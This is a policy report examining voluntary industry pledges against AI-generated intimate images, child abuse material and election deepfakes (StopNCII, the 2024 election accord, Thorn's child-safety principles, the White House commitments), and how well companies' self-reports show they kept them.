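# Voluntary industry pledges against abusive AI-generated media, and whether they were kept

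## The coalitions, their members and the abuse they target

A voluntary commitment, or pledge, is a public promise that no law or contract obliges a company to keep. Since 2021 technology companies have made several about synthetic media, meaning images, audio and video made or altered with artificial intelligence (AI). The main ones belong to three schemes. StopNCII, a service that a British charity launched in December 2021, helps websites block intimate images shared without the consent of the person in them. The Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections, from February 2024, deals with faked candidates and false voting information. The Safety by Design principles, from April 2024, deal with generative AI and the sexual abuse of children.

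Judging whether a company kept its pledge starts with the wording, which determines what the company owed. The next evidence is the companies' own reports, first on the election accord and then on the child-safety principles, followed by outsiders' tests of image generators and AI labels. StopNCII can be checked more directly, since a member either matches images against the shared list or does not. The report then covers the small signatories, the services that never signed, and the social network X, which joined more than one scheme. Whether the abuse fell is a separate question from whether companies kept their pledges, and it needs its own evidence. The findings also bear on how pledges compare with law, and how pledges about images compare with pledges about far more dangerous uses of AI.

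### The abuse

Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) means pictures or video of sexually explicit conduct involving a minor. Under the definition in *Safety by Design for Generative AI* (2024), a handbook from the American child-protection nonprofit Thorn, the child need not be taking part in a sexual act, and the age that counts as a minor varies by country. CSAM is AI-generated if generative AI produced the whole image or added elements to an existing one. Offenders alter old abuse images, which victimises the same child again, sexualise ordinary photos of real children, and produce images of children who do not exist. Images of invented children also do harm, because they add to the files investigators must sort through to find a child in danger. Companies and others reported more than 104 million files of suspected CSAM in the United States in 2023, and Thorn (2024) judged the AI-generated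 share small but growing.

Non-consensual intimate images (NCII) are sexual or nude images of an adult that someone shares, or fabricates, without that person's consent. Harlan, Jo and Crockett (2026), in *Mapping the Burden*, also count threats to share such images as abuse. They cite US government survey data in which more than 2.3 million adult women reported that intimate images of them had been shared without their consent. The figure does not separate real images from fakes. Many of the fakes come from nudify services, which are apps, sites or models that turn an ordinary photo of a person into a fake nude. If the person in the photo is a child, the result is child sexual abuse material (CSAM). StopNCII takes cases only from adults, so material from a single app can fall under two different schemes.

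A deepfake is a realistic AI-made or AI-altered image, audio or video of a real person. The election accord covers deepfakes of candidates, election officials and other important figures in a vote, as well as AI-made media that misinform people about when, where or how to vote. O'Brien and Swenson (2024), in *Tech giants sign voluntary accord to combat election deepfakes generated with AI*, gave examples from the months before the signing. Automated calls in a cloned voice of President Biden told people not to vote in the New Hampshire primary, and days before an election in Slovakia, a fake recording had a liberal candidate discussing how to rig it. In a harder case they reported, an Indonesian party leader posted a video of the dead dictator Suharto and disclosed that it was AI-made. Critics also called that manipulation, but the accord targets undisclosed fakes.

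### Where companies can act

A fake image usually involves several companies before anyone sees it. A developer first collects training data and can filter abuse images out of it, but the model can still produce such images by combining things it learned from separate, lawful pictures.

Once the model exists, the developer can test it, refuse requests and block outputs. The developer can also add a provenance signal, which is attached data or a hidden watermark showing where media came from and whether AI made it. Most of these controls depend on the model running on the developer's servers. If a model is open-weight, anyone can download, run and modify its parameters (the numbers set by training), so users can remove the developer's refusals and filters.

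Sites that host models are the next point of control. Civitai and Hugging Face, for example, can refuse or remove models that outside developers publish there. Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell (2025), cited by Harlan and colleagues, found nearly 35,000 downloadable deepfake model variants, 96 per cent of them aimed at women.

The social networks and pornography sites where images spread usually detect them with hashes. A hash is a short code computed from a file, which lets a site recognise the file without storing it. A perceptual hash can also match near copies. Unlike a provenance signal, a hash doesn't show how an image was made. Hashing works only for images that somebody has already found and submitted, so a new fake goes undetected until the victim obtains a copy.

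Search engines and app stores, the last link in the chain, are where people start looking for nudify services. Puglielli and Craanen (2025), of the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research group on extremism and online harm, searched Google, Yahoo and Bing for such tools and found at least one in the first 20 results on each. The Tech Transparency Project, an American watchdog, reported in 2026 that the nudify apps it found in Apple's and Google's stores had been downloaded 483 million times in total. Thorn's *Safety by Design* (2025), a review of the first year of the child-safety principles, described hosting and search as "untapped chokepoints". To concentrate on companies closer to the AI itself, Thorn's handbook had left out app stores and the firms that register web addresses. Harlan and colleagues argue that cloud providers and payment processors should also be held responsible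 for the trade.

### The three schemes

The South West Grid for Learning (SWGfL), a British online-safety charity, runs StopNCII through its Revenge Porn Helpline. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, supplied funding and technical expertise, according to the helpline's *StopNCII.org has launched*. More than 50 non-governmental organisations backed the launch, according to Davis (2021), *Strengthening Our Efforts Against the Spread of Non-Consensual Intimate Images*. Companies join mainly by connecting to the service rather than by signing a text, and StopNCII calls its members "partners". An adult creates hashes of their images on their own device, StopNCII passes the hashes to the partners, and each partner looks for matches that break its own rules. By 2026 there were two grades of membership, "approved participant" and "programme partner". Both use the matching technology, according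 to *How Do You Want to Partner with StopNCII.org?*, and the only difference in the published comparison is that the website shows the logos of programme partners but only the names of approved participants.

Companies signed and announced the election accord on 16 February 2024 at the Munich Security Conference, an annual meeting on defence and foreign policy, in a year when more than 40 countries were to vote. The signatories called it a "voluntary framework of principles and actions" (Munich Security Conference, *A Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections*, 2024). It had seven goals and eight commitments that ran through 2024. Twenty companies signed at the launch and the number later reached 27, although *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025), from the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute in New York, gives 27 for the day itself. The conference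 has since organised meetings among the signatories.

Thorn and All Tech Is Human, a nonprofit network for people working on responsible technology, announced the child-safety principles on 23 April 2024. There are nine principles, three each for developing, deploying and maintaining a generative AI system, and every signatory also agreed to publish progress updates. Thorn's press release that day listed nine founding companies. *All Tech Is Human Partners with Thorn and Leading Tech Companies* (Polgar, 2024) listed the same nine plus Amazon, and Thorn's later account confirms that there were ten. Invoke, which makes image-generation software, joined in July 2024 and promised a report every three months.

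### Who joined what

The table combines three lists. SWGfL's *StopNCII.org Being Used to Protect 2,000,000 Images Online* (2025) lists the partners as of the end of 2025. The Munich Security Conference's *A Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections* lists 27 signatories. *Safety by Design* (Portnoff and Simpson, 2025), Thorn's first annual progress report on all signatories, lists eleven companies.

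| Company | StopNCII (late 2025) | Election accord | Child-safety principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Yes: Facebook, Instagram, Threads | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft | Yes: Bing only | Yes; its subsidiaries GitHub and LinkedIn also signed | Yes |
| Google | Not listed; partnership for Search announced September 2025 | Yes | Yes |
| Amazon | No | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | No | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic | No | Yes | Yes |
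| Stability AI | No | Yes | Yes |
| Mistral AI | No | No | Yes |
| Civitai | No | No | Yes |
| Invoke | No | No | Yes, from July 2024 |
| TikTok | Yes, from December 2022 | Yes | No |
| Snap | Yes | Yes | No |
| X | Yes, from September 2025 | Yes | No |
| xAI | No | No | No |
| Midjourney | No | No | No |
| Hugging Face | No | No | No |
| Apple | No | No | No |

Only Meta and Microsoft appear in all three columns. Google came close. Hunt (2025) wrote in *Developing a new partnership to combat non-consensual intimate imagery on Search* in September 2025 that Google would start using StopNCII's hashes "over the next few months", but SWGfL did not yet list the company as a partner at the end of the year. X and xAI, the developer of the chatbot Grok, need separate rows because X's signature on the election accord does not make xAI a signatory.

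A "No" does not always mean that a company refused to do something it should have done. Anthropic, for example, runs no social network where intimate images could circulate, so it would have few images to match through StopNCII. The gaps in the last column are harder to explain. The child-safety principles also cover fighting CSAM on platforms, and Thorn's handbook lists TikTok, X and Snapchat as examples of social platforms, but none of the three companies signed. Hugging Face and the chatbot developer Inflection helped write the handbook but are not listed as signatories either.

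A "Yes" can require very little of a company. Portnoff and Simpson report that Anthropic released no model with image, video or audio output in the period under review, which made the promises about image generators easy for it to keep. Civitai and Invoke train no models of their own, so the principle on training data requires nothing of them. Mistral AI takes its image generation from another company, Black Forest Labs, which has joined none of the three schemes. No nudify service appears on any of the lists of signatories. A pledge should therefore be judged by its coverage, the share of the relevant firms, products or content that it reaches, and the number of signatories is a poor guide to that.

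Membership also changes. SWGfL's *New Industry Partners Join StopNCII.org* records that the dating-app company Bumble joined StopNCII together with TikTok, and an earlier SWGfL list of twelve partners included the games company Niantic. Neither Bumble nor Niantic was on the list of late 2025. Defection is a signatory's failure to do what it pledged, by breach, neglect or withdrawal. A missing name does not prove defection, since the company may have sold the product in question, but a reader holding a company to its membership has to check the date of the list. A firm that never joined is a non-member and cannot defect, however harmful its product.

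### Why companies sign

At the Munich launch, the companies spoke mostly of public duty, but also gave some business reasons. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said the task was "bigger than any one company". Kent Walker of Google said "we can't let digital abuse threaten AI's generational opportunity" (Munich Security Conference, *The launch of the AI Elections Accord*, 2024). StopNCII's partners tend to give practical reasons. Reddit said the partnership had considerably strengthened its detection, and SafetyKit, which sells safety software to businesses, said its customers had wanted the feature.

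Several signatories of the child-safety principles described them as a continuation of work they were already doing. OpenAI's Chelsea Carlson pointed to the safeguards already in ChatGPT and the image generator DALL-E, and Google's Laurie Richardson said the principles would "complement" existing efforts. That may well be true, but a company can keep a promise to do what it already does without doing anything new, so it is harder to credit the pledge with any change.

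Sceptics say the companies risked little by signing. O'Brien and Swenson noted that the accord did not commit its signatories to ban or remove deepfakes, and thought its vague terms had probably helped to attract such a varied group. Clegg more or less agreed about the terms but considered them a virtue, because the accord was not meant to put a "straitjacket" on anyone. Rachel Orey of the Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank, thought the companies had a real interest in keeping their tools from being used for election fraud, but that the test would be whether they followed through.

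Critics also suspect that companies join these coalitions to delay legislation or prepare for it. When the accord appeared, the US Congress had passed no law on AI in politics. The timing of two StopNCII partnerships suggests that the law may have played a part. The Take It Down Act, a US law that makes platforms remove NCII within 48 hours of a valid request, passed in May 2025, and its platform duties took effect a year later. X joined StopNCII and Google announced its partnership between those dates, in a week when SWGfL (2025) was hosting a summit on NCII at Google's London office. SWGfL expected the Act to bring in more platforms, and StopNCII advertises help with legal compliance to prospective members. Campaigners welcomed Google's move as significant but overdue, according to The Star's *Google plans partnership to fight nonconsensual images* (2025). None of this proves that the companies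 joined because of the law, and a partner that blocks an image before anyone has complained does more than the Act's removal rule requires.

Harlan and colleagues are harsher, arguing that technical means of preventing NCII already exist across the industry and that leaving their use voluntary suggests companies have put profit ahead of protection. (Crockett, the third author, consults for StopNCII, among others, and so is not hostile to voluntary tools.) On the election accord, the Brennan Center objected in 2024 that the pledges were "entirely unenforceable" and came with no means of measuring the signatories' progress. The lack of measurement is the more serious problem for anyone trying to find out what happened. The child-safety principles at least obliged companies to report, and StopNCII's partners have a specific tool that they either use or don't, but the accord asked for "transparency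 to the public" and left each company to decide what that meant.

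## Turning a pledge into duties that can be checked

Pledges against abusive media usually mix expressions of concern, general goals and promises, and a company can keep or break only the promises. The first step in judging a signatory is to pull out the promises and ask of each one who must act, what they must do, on which products, to what standard, by when, and what evidence would show an outsider that they did it. A missing answer is worth recording, because someone, probably the company, will have to supply it later.

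*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) similarly turned eight general AI safety commitments that companies made in 2023 into a detailed rubric, and scored 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed. The average score was 53 per cent, and OpenAI's was the highest at 83.3 per cent. Eleven of the 16 scored zero on securing model weights (a model's parameters) against theft. A company with good security that published nothing about it would also score zero, so a zero doesn't show that a company neglected security. The researchers recommended making vague commitments more specific and having companies disclose verifiable information about how they meet them.

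### The election accord

The goals are easy to confuse with the commitments in the text that the Munich Security Conference published. O'Brien and Swenson's opening sentence quotes the phrase "reasonable precautions", which comes from the first goal, "researching, investing in, and/or deploying" such precautions. Because of the "and/or", a company could advance this goal by doing only research. "Swift and proportionate responses" also comes from a goal, and none of the commitments sets a response time. The fifth goal is to collectively evaluate how the companies' efforts turned out, but no commitment provides for this, unless sharing best practices counts.

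The accord targets faked candidates and false voting information, but its commitments cover only "convincing" audio, video and images. They do not cover written text, such as a chatbot's answer that gives the wrong polling date. They also leave out "cheapfakes", the signatories' word for traditional manipulations, although the signatories acknowledged that these can serve the same purpose. The signatories did not specify whom a fake must convince, so a platform that left up a clumsy video of a candidate could argue that the accord never covered it.

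The signatories also limited the accord to certain products. It covers large-scale public platforms and open foundational models, but they left out models or demos meant for research or primarily for business customers, reasoning that these carry different risks. A developer that sells an image generator mainly to other companies therefore has no duties under the accord for that product, even if a customer's app produces fake candidates. The accord sets no threshold for "primarily" or "large-scale", so each developer can classify its own products.

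| Commitment | Who can act on it | Words that limit it | Evidence that would show it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Develop and use technology, including provenance signals | Mostly AI developers | "working toward", "as appropriate" | Readable signals in files from the company's own generators |
| 2. Assess models for election-deepfake risk | Developers of models in scope | The stated aim is to "understand" the risks | A dated assessment, and the changes that followed |
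| 3. Detect deceptive content | Platforms | "seeking to", "might include" | A description of the method, with numbers found |
| 4. Address what they detect | Platforms | "seeking to appropriately address" | A policy, and records of labels or removals |
| 5. Share practices, tools and signals | All signatories | "exploring pathways" | A tool or exchange in actual use |
| 6. Tell the public what they are doing | All signatories | "for instance" | A published policy or update |
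| 7. Engage with civil society and academics | All signatories | "continuing", "established channels" | Named meetings and what came of them |
| 8. Support public awareness | All signatories | "for instance", "otherwise supporting" | Campaigns, grants or user tools |

Two of the platform commitments weaken each other. The fourth requires a platform to address the deceptive content "we detect", but the third only requires it to be "seeking to" detect any, so a platform that searches less will find less to address. The third also lists possible methods, including a way for the public to report suspected fakes. On a literal reading, a report button that the platform had before it signed might be enough. Both commitments cover content meant for public distribution, so they exclude private messages.

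The second commitment is firmer, because "assessing" has no "seeking to" in front of it. But companies don't have to publish their assessments, so outsiders may never learn whether they took place. The sixth is easier to check because it involves publishing something, but a single policy page would satisfy the wording. It therefore helps to judge how easily a commitment can be checked separately from how much it demands.

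Several signatories could meet much of the pledge with policies they already had. Bond (2024), in *Tech giants pledge action against deceptive AI in elections*, pointed out that Meta, TikTok and Google already required users to disclose realistic AI-generated posts, and that OpenAI already banned the use of its tools for political campaigning. The pledge includes no metric, auditor or penalty, so the Brennan Center had no agreed measure when it scored the signatories' reports in 2025.

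The accord's only exact term is its deadline, "through 2024", so the companies owed nothing further under it from 1 January 2025. In October 2026 senior Democratic lawmakers accused technology firms of "backsliding" on election security before the midterms (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Democrats warn tech firms of election security 'backsliding' ahead of midterms*). They may well be right, but a company that dropped a safeguard in 2026 did not break the accord by doing so.

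### The child-safety principles

The nine child-safety principles are, in Thorn's own terms, sub-principles of three broader ones:

- **Develop:** source training data responsibly and keep abuse material out of it; stress-test models during development; build in provenance signals that hold up against misuse.
- **Deploy:** guard products against abusive content and conduct; host models responsibly; encourage developers to take ownership of safety.
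- **Maintain:** keep services from widening access to harmful tools; invest in research; fight abuse material on the company's platforms.

Some of the wording is much firmer than the accord's. Signatories promised to detect and remove abuse material from their training data and to report confirmed CSAM to the authorities. They also promised to remove nudify services that target children, and models built to produce CSAM, from their platforms and search results. These promises are not qualified by "seeking to", and the pledge has no end date. Besides images, it covers what Thorn calls child sexual exploitation material (CSEM), which includes grooming messages and sexual extortion texts.

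The wording is weaker where the technology is less mature. The companies would deploy provenance solutions "such as considering incorporating watermarking", and only "as technically feasible". Outsiders cannot check whether a company has considered watermarking. Developers also need only "endeavor" to publish information about their models, including a section on child safety.

The companies signed only the principles. Thorn's 2024 handbook, *Safety by Design for Generative AI*, also has a longer list of recommended mitigations, which are practical steps for carrying the principles out. For each one, it gives an estimated impact ("incremental" or "significant"), whether one organisation can act alone, and which kinds of company it suits. A signatory can adopt all, some or none of them, because Thorn presented them as steps that "may be applied". The original aim seems to have been more ambitious.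 *Reducing the Risk of Synthetic Content*, which Thorn and All Tech Is Human submitted to the US standards agency NIST while the handbook was nearing completion, describes a working group meant to have companies define and endorse a set of mitigations.

The choice between principle and mitigation matters in practice. Under the principle, a company considers watermarking, while the matching mitigation is to "include content provenance by default". The principle on stress-testing is to do "structured, scalable and consistent" work. Under the mitigation, developers should also test throughout development and after any update that measurably raises the risk, make sure the new version is less able to produce the abusive content in response to the same request, and document their procedures. An auditor could check most of that against dated records. The mitigations have weaknesses too. The one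 on keeping images of children apart from adult sexual content in training data is limited to "best efforts" and covers only open-source models.

Companies also chose how often to report. Thorn and All Tech Is Human recommended every three months for all of them, according to *Safety by Design Three-Month Progress Report* (Portnoff, 2024). Civitai, Invoke and Metaphysic (which makes AI video for film studios) agreed, and the other eight chose once a year. In *Generative AI Principles to Prevent Child Sexual Abuse*, Stability AI also gave a date, committing to annual transparency reports "as of 2025", which is among the easiest promises in the scheme to check. Companies reported on their own progress through a Thorn survey, and Thorn did not audit their answers. Thorn hopes to move to outside audits through technical standards, and its accountability plan describes its work with standards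 bodies as "opening the door for third party auditing".

Companies can also alter the pledge when they announce it. Meta published the principles with the phrase "to be applied as appropriate", which is not in Thorn's common text. After the promise to remove nudify services and abusive models, Meta's version has a note in brackets limiting that promise to search engines and to public-facing providers of other developers' models. Read literally, the note exempts Facebook and Instagram, because they are social networks. Meta has a separate rule against promoting such services on its platforms, so the practical effect may be small, but a company can change its own rules without breaking a pledge. Anyone checking a signatory needs to read both the shared text and the company's own version.

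### What a StopNCII partner undertakes

StopNCII partners make a much smaller written promise than signatories of the other two schemes, but it is concrete. They agree to check uploads against the hashes and review the matches. One answer in StopNCII's *FAQ* says the platform removes any image that matches, while another says it reviews the match to see whether it breaks the platform's policies. The second answer is the better guide, since *How StopNCII.org Works* also makes removal depend on the platform's "intimate image abuse policy". SWGfL describes an even earlier condition, under which a match goes to moderators only if it meets the partner's policy requirements.

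So two partners can treat the same image differently and both keep their pledges. StopNCII counts pictures of people in underwear as intimate. A partner whose own rules cover only nudity could match such a picture, review it and leave it up without breaking its pledge, though the victim would reasonably feel let down. To judge a partner, an outsider therefore needs to know its policy on intimate images as well as whether it is on the list of partners.

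Some failures are also excusable, because StopNCII covers public-facing services but not encrypted messaging, and a hash may not match an altered copy. An unaltered copy that stays on a partner's public pages is much stronger evidence that something went wrong, though the image may not break that partner's policy. StopNCII gives victims some evidence through a case page that shows whether a partner has blocked the image.

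### The White House commitments of September 2024

In May 2024 the Biden administration issued a call to action on image-based sexual abuse, a term that covers both NCII and CSAM. The White House (2024) listed things that companies "could" do, such as app stores curbing apps that sexualise photos without consent. On 12 September the White House (2024) announced that Adobe, Anthropic, Cohere, Microsoft, OpenAI and the data provider Common Crawl had committed to sourcing their datasets responsibly and safeguarding them from image-based sexual abuse. All except Common Crawl also committed to feedback loops and repeated stress-testing, and, "when appropriate and depending on the purpose of the model", to removing nude images from training data.

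The first two clauses repeat, almost word for word, the headings of two child-safety sub-principles in Thorn's text. Thorn's text follows each heading with several sentences of instructions, including the duty to detect, remove and report, but the White House version has only the headings. Adobe and Cohere, which had not signed Thorn's principles, therefore promised less than Anthropic, which had. The White House text also extends the promises to images of adults.

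The third clause attracted the most attention, and a careless reader could overrate it. ABC News' *Tech companies commit to fighting harmful AI sexual imagery* opens with the companies' pledge to remove nude images from their data, but the condition appears only in the next paragraph. That condition lets each company decide which models the promise applies to.

The announcement also has a second list of actions, by companies that had not necessarily made the three commitments. Google "continues to take actions" on its platforms, and Snap promised stronger reporting processes. GitHub had already changed its rules to prohibit sharing software designed for making NCII, which anyone can check by reading them. Payment companies Cash App and Square said they were curbing services to businesses that produce or publish the abuse. The 19th (2024) noted that some of the larger companies were repeating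 earlier announcements. Google and Meta appear only in this second list, and Apple and Amazon appear in neither.

The text remains on the official archived website of the Biden White House, under a notice that the material is historical and "frozen in time". The companies made the commitments publicly and with no end date, so the change of government did not cancel them. But the announcement set no reporting schedule, and the administration that secured the commitments is no longer in office to follow up on them.

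A working group led by three American advocacy organisations published a separate set of voluntary principles on image-based sexual abuse the same day. The Center for Democracy & Technology's *Companies, Civil Society, Academics Announce Voluntary Principles to Combat Image-Based Sexual Abuse* (2024) lists the first corporate signatories as Aylo, Bumble, Discord, Hugging Face, Match Group, Meta, Microsoft and TikTok. The 19th reported that X had also signed, but X is not on that list and may have joined later. The organisers presented the principles as a guide for industry, and Mary Anne Franks of the Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, one of the three organisations, said the "real measure" would be implementation.

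### A strong clause beside a weak one

The child-safety principles and the White House commitments both have a clause on cleaning training data, so they make a fair comparison.

| Question | Child-safety principles, April 2024 | White House commitments, September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | "Detect and remove CSAM and CSEM from your training data", and report confirmed CSAM | Remove nude images "when appropriate and depending on the purpose of the model" |
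| Who must act? | Every signatory that trains models | Adobe, Anthropic, Cohere, Microsoft, OpenAI |
| On which products? | All training data | Models for which the company finds it appropriate |
| To what standard? | Removal and reporting; no required accuracy | None |
| By when? | No date, but regular progress reports | No date and no reports |
| What evidence? | Share of datasets checked, tools used, reports to authorities | A list of filtered datasets, with reasons for the exceptions |

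The first clause is far from perfect, since the company holds most of the evidence, but a company can still be shown to have broken it. Researchers at the Stanford Internet Observatory found thousands of images of child sexual abuse in one of the largest open datasets used to train image generators, according to The 19th. If they found such images in a signatory's training data, the company would have to explain why they were there. Finding nude images of adults in the data of a company that made the White House commitment would not show that it had broken that commitment.

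### Strict and generous readings

A generous reader counts any honest effort as compliance and lets the company decide what "appropriate" means. A strict reader holds the company to the action it promised and expects it to disclose when it relies on a hedge and explain why. For example, the accord promises "working toward" attaching machine-readable information to AI-generated media. A generous reader would accept a research project, while a strict reader would expect to find this information in actual files by the end of 2024, or an explanation of why it was missing.

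Portnoff read the child-safety principles strictly and set out, under each sub-principle, what Civitai still had to do to meet the commitment. On provenance, she wrote that it would need to ensure that images from the models it runs on its own servers carry provenance information robust enough to survive misuse. This goes well beyond "considering" a watermark, but it seems a fair reading because the sub-principle's heading is about employing provenance "with adversarial misuse in mind".

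There are good reasons for flexible wording. The election accord's signatories included a chip designer and two security companies as well as social networks, and a single detailed rule would have been meaningless for some of them. Removing political content also risks suppressing legitimate speech, and the signatories promised to take care with satire, documentary and political expression. Clegg said that each company "quite rightly has its own set of content policies". Nude images raise a similar difficulty because some have scientific or artistic value, as Brandie Nonnecke of the University of California, Berkeley, told The 19th. O'Brien and Swenson's point that vague terms attract signatories fits X especially well. X was a surprising signatory, and Elon Musk, who calls himself a free speech absolutist, would probably not have agreed to a general duty to remove deepfakes.

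The phrase "seek to" was in use before any of these schemes began. In the UK government's *Voluntary Principles to Counter Online Child Sexual Exploitation and Abuse*, last updated in 2022, companies "seek to" prevent known CSAM from being available on their services. No company can promise to catch everything. Metaphysic said its own detector of sexual content was about 95 per cent accurate, and that its tools for estimating age were less accurate.

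Critics object that a pledge creates no real duty if no company can fail it. Nonnecke warned that with voluntary commitments companies can "set the exam they are then graded on", though she also thought such commitments were among the most efficient tools available while Congress failed to legislate. Public Citizen, an advocacy group, took a similar view of the election accord in *Tech Accord Will Help Protect Elections from AI*. It welcomed the self-policing as useful but "not enough", and wanted companies to hold back risky technology, especially text-to-video, until adequate safeguards existed.

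The objection applies to some hedges but not others. Flexibility over method does little harm, since a list of examples after "such as" or "might include" lets a chatbot developer and a video platform reach the same result in different ways. "Within the bounds of law", which qualifies the stress-testing clause, refers to a standard the company doesn't control, and it addresses a real legal problem, because even trying to generate CSAM for a test may be a crime. "Technically feasible" can be tested roughly by looking at what competitors with similar products have managed. "As appropriate" and "when appropriate" are worse, because they let the company decide whether to act at all, and there is no outside standard for checking that decision.

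A strict reading suits most clauses, with allowance for limits that an outsider can confirm. Where the only limit is the company's own judgement, it makes sense to ask the company for its reasoning. A developer that kept nude images in a dataset under the White House commitment should be able to name the models that needed them and explain why. If it won't, the clause should be recorded as unproven rather than kept or broken.

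## Scoring company self-reports: the election accord

For most of the election accord's signatories, the main public evidence of whether they kept their commitments is their own reports, and the accord did not specify what to report or when. At the outset, the Brennan Center (2024) asked for monthly reports that included how much AI-generated content each company had removed and how many people it employed to identify it. By May 2024 Senator Mark Warner, who chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, wanted the companies to "show us the beef", according to CyberScoop's *AI companies promise to protect our elections* (2024). Dave Leichtman of Microsoft told the same outlet that "the proof is in the pudding" and that he hoped the Brennan Center would agree after the US election that the companies had done a good job. The Brennan Center published its assessment in February 2025.

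### How the reviewers rated companies

The Brennan Center drew on three opportunities for companies to report on their commitments. Sen. Mark Warner wrote to the signatories on 14 May 2024 and gave them ten days to answer nine questions (Sen. Mark Warner's office, 2024). Updates on work done between February and September then appeared on the accord's website. On 18 December the Brennan Center emailed all 27 signatories, asked for a statement by 16 January, and suggested they address each commitment separately.

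The reviewers rated each company on each of the eight commitments, separately for each occasion. They explained the ratings in an appendix, *How Tech Companies Performed on Their Promises to Protect Elections from AI* (2025):

- **Met per self-report:** the company described specific actions covering the full breadth of the commitment. In practice this meant most of the example actions in the accord.
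- **Partially satisfied per self-report:** the company gave some evidence, such as a broad initiative without details.
- **Not met or no information provided:** the company sent no report, or sent one that did not deal with the commitment.
- **Not applicable:** the company said the commitment did not apply to it, or its products made the commitment unreasonable. The reviewers did not expect Arm, which designs processors, to have a policy on deceptive posts.

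The scorers were stricter where the accord used binding language ("by sharing best practices") than where it offered suggestions ("this might include"). They read the web pages that companies linked to, but accepted every claim as true and checked none against outside evidence. A score of "met" therefore means that a company described enough relevant work, whether or not the work happened or helped.

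### Who replied

The table counts the replies in the Brennan Center's (2025) company-by-company sheet and how many of them were rated "not met." It leaves out commitments that did not apply.

| Occasion | Companies that replied | "Not met" ratings within the replies |
|---|---|---|
| Warner's letter, May 2024 | 22 of the 26 he contacted | 39 of 160 (24 per cent) |
| Accord website, September 2024 | 14 of 27 | 46 of 106 (43 per cent) |
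| Brennan Center email, December 2024 | 12 of 27 | 31 of 88 (35 per cent) |

The first row matches the Brennan Center's figure of 85 per cent. Twenty companies replied to Sen. Mark Warner, and Microsoft's letter also covered its subsidiaries LinkedIn and GitHub. Gen, Inflection, NetApp and Nota did not reply, according to his office's *Chairman Warner Shares Responses from AI Companies on Efforts to Crack Down* (2024). Warner did not contact the advertising-technology company Zefr, which had probably not joined yet, since CyberScoop counted 26 signatories that week.

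The Brennan Center wrote that fewer than half of the companies filed an update on the accord's website. That is true only if LinkedIn and GitHub count as part of Microsoft, which gives 12 of 25. Counted separately, 14 of 27 filed, slightly more than half. Either way, fewer signatories filed an update than answered Senator Warner, and the updates left out more than the answers did.

Six companies replied every time: ElevenLabs (which makes AI voices), Google, LG AI Research, Microsoft, OpenAI and TikTok.

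The Brennan Center found that companies addressed on average 66.4 per cent of "the total eight commitments", "effectively overlooking 2.5". These figures don't quite match, because 66.4 per cent of eight is 5.3, which leaves 2.7. The "not applicable" ratings probably explain the gap. Among the reports that companies sent, an average of about 7.4 commitments applied, and a third of 7.4 is about 2.5. So the percentage seems to refer to the commitments that applied to each company, not all eight. The difference is small, but anyone who scores pledges this way should state which total a percentage refers to.

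### A detailed answer and a vague one

The Brennan Center singled out Google's reply to Warner on public education as a good report. Google described election information panels on several of its services, €25 million for media literacy programmes, and support for the Global Fact Check Fund, which supports fact-checkers. An outsider could look for the panels and ask who received the money. (The main text of the review describes the €25 million as a contribution to the fund, while the appendix and the ratings sheet treat them as separate items. Even careful reviewers can garble a self-report.)

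X wrote to Warner that its safety teams "remain alert to any attempt to manipulate the platform". It added that it was working on a feature to let users label AI-generated posts and was "exploring" ways to detect them. It also reported 330 million impressions for conversation about AI on a single day in May, but that figure doesn't measure what X did about fakes. The reviewers rated its answer on detection as partial because X named no detection technology. They gave X a "met" on addressing deceptive content because of its rules against manipulated media, though they could not judge from the reply how often X enforced those rules.

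Warner had a similar complaint about the companies in general. In August 2024 he welcomed their policies and testing but criticised a "very concerning lack of specificity and resourcing on enforcement". He was also disappointed that few of them offered clear channels for reporting impersonation, and worried that the industry had no robust, standard way to share information about harmful fakes.

### The composite score

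The reviewers then gave each company one final rating per commitment, by taking the best of its three. OpenAI shows what this does.

| Commitment | Reply to Warner | Website update | Email to Brennan Center | Composite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Technology, including provenance | Met | Met | Met | **Met** |
| 2. Assess models | Not met | Not met | Met | **Met** |
| 3. Detect | Partial | Partial | Met | **Met** |
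| 4. Address | Met | Met | Partial | **Met** |
| 5. Share across industry | Met | Partial | Met | **Met** |
| 6. Transparency | Partial | Met | Met | **Met** |
| 7. Engage civil society | Met | Met | Met | **Met** |
| 8. Public awareness | Met | Met | Met | **Met** |
| **Number met** | 5 | 5 | 7 | **8** |

OpenAI ended with a perfect score although none of its three reports earned one. This way of counting can be defended, since a company that has explained its content policy once should not lose marks for leaving it out of a later email, and the reviewers wanted to capture each company's fullest account. But the method can only raise a score, so it ignores any sign that a company stopped doing something between May and December. It also favors companies with enough staff to answer every request.

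Amazon's composite is harder to defend. Its reply to Warner did not show that it had evaluated its services for election deepfakes, so the reviewers gave it a partial rating on assessing models. Its later reply, in the emails that the Brennan Center (2025) released, describes extensive testing of the company's Nova models for threats such as chemical and biological weapons but does not mention elections. The reviewers rated that reply "met", which made Amazon's composite for assessing election risk "met".

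The rating of Google's January 2025 email has a similar problem. On the accord, the email only referred the reviewers to Google's September update. They had rated that update "partially met" on public awareness but rated the email "met", though it added nothing on the subject. This did not change Google's composite, because they had already rated its reply to Warner "met". The inconsistency shows how much a rating can depend on who reads the report, and having two people rate every report separately would probably have caught it.

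### Silence counted as failure

The method readily gives companies credit for what they claim, but it rates a commitment "not met" when a company doesn't report on it. Of the 336 "not met" ratings, 220 (65.5 per cent) came from reports that companies never sent, and the other 34.5 per cent from commitments they left out of reports they did send. Meta, for example, received eight for not answering the December email, after two fairly full reports earlier in the year. NetApp and Zefr never reported and ended with "not met" on all eight commitments. The ratings don't show whether these two companies did nothing or acted without reporting it.

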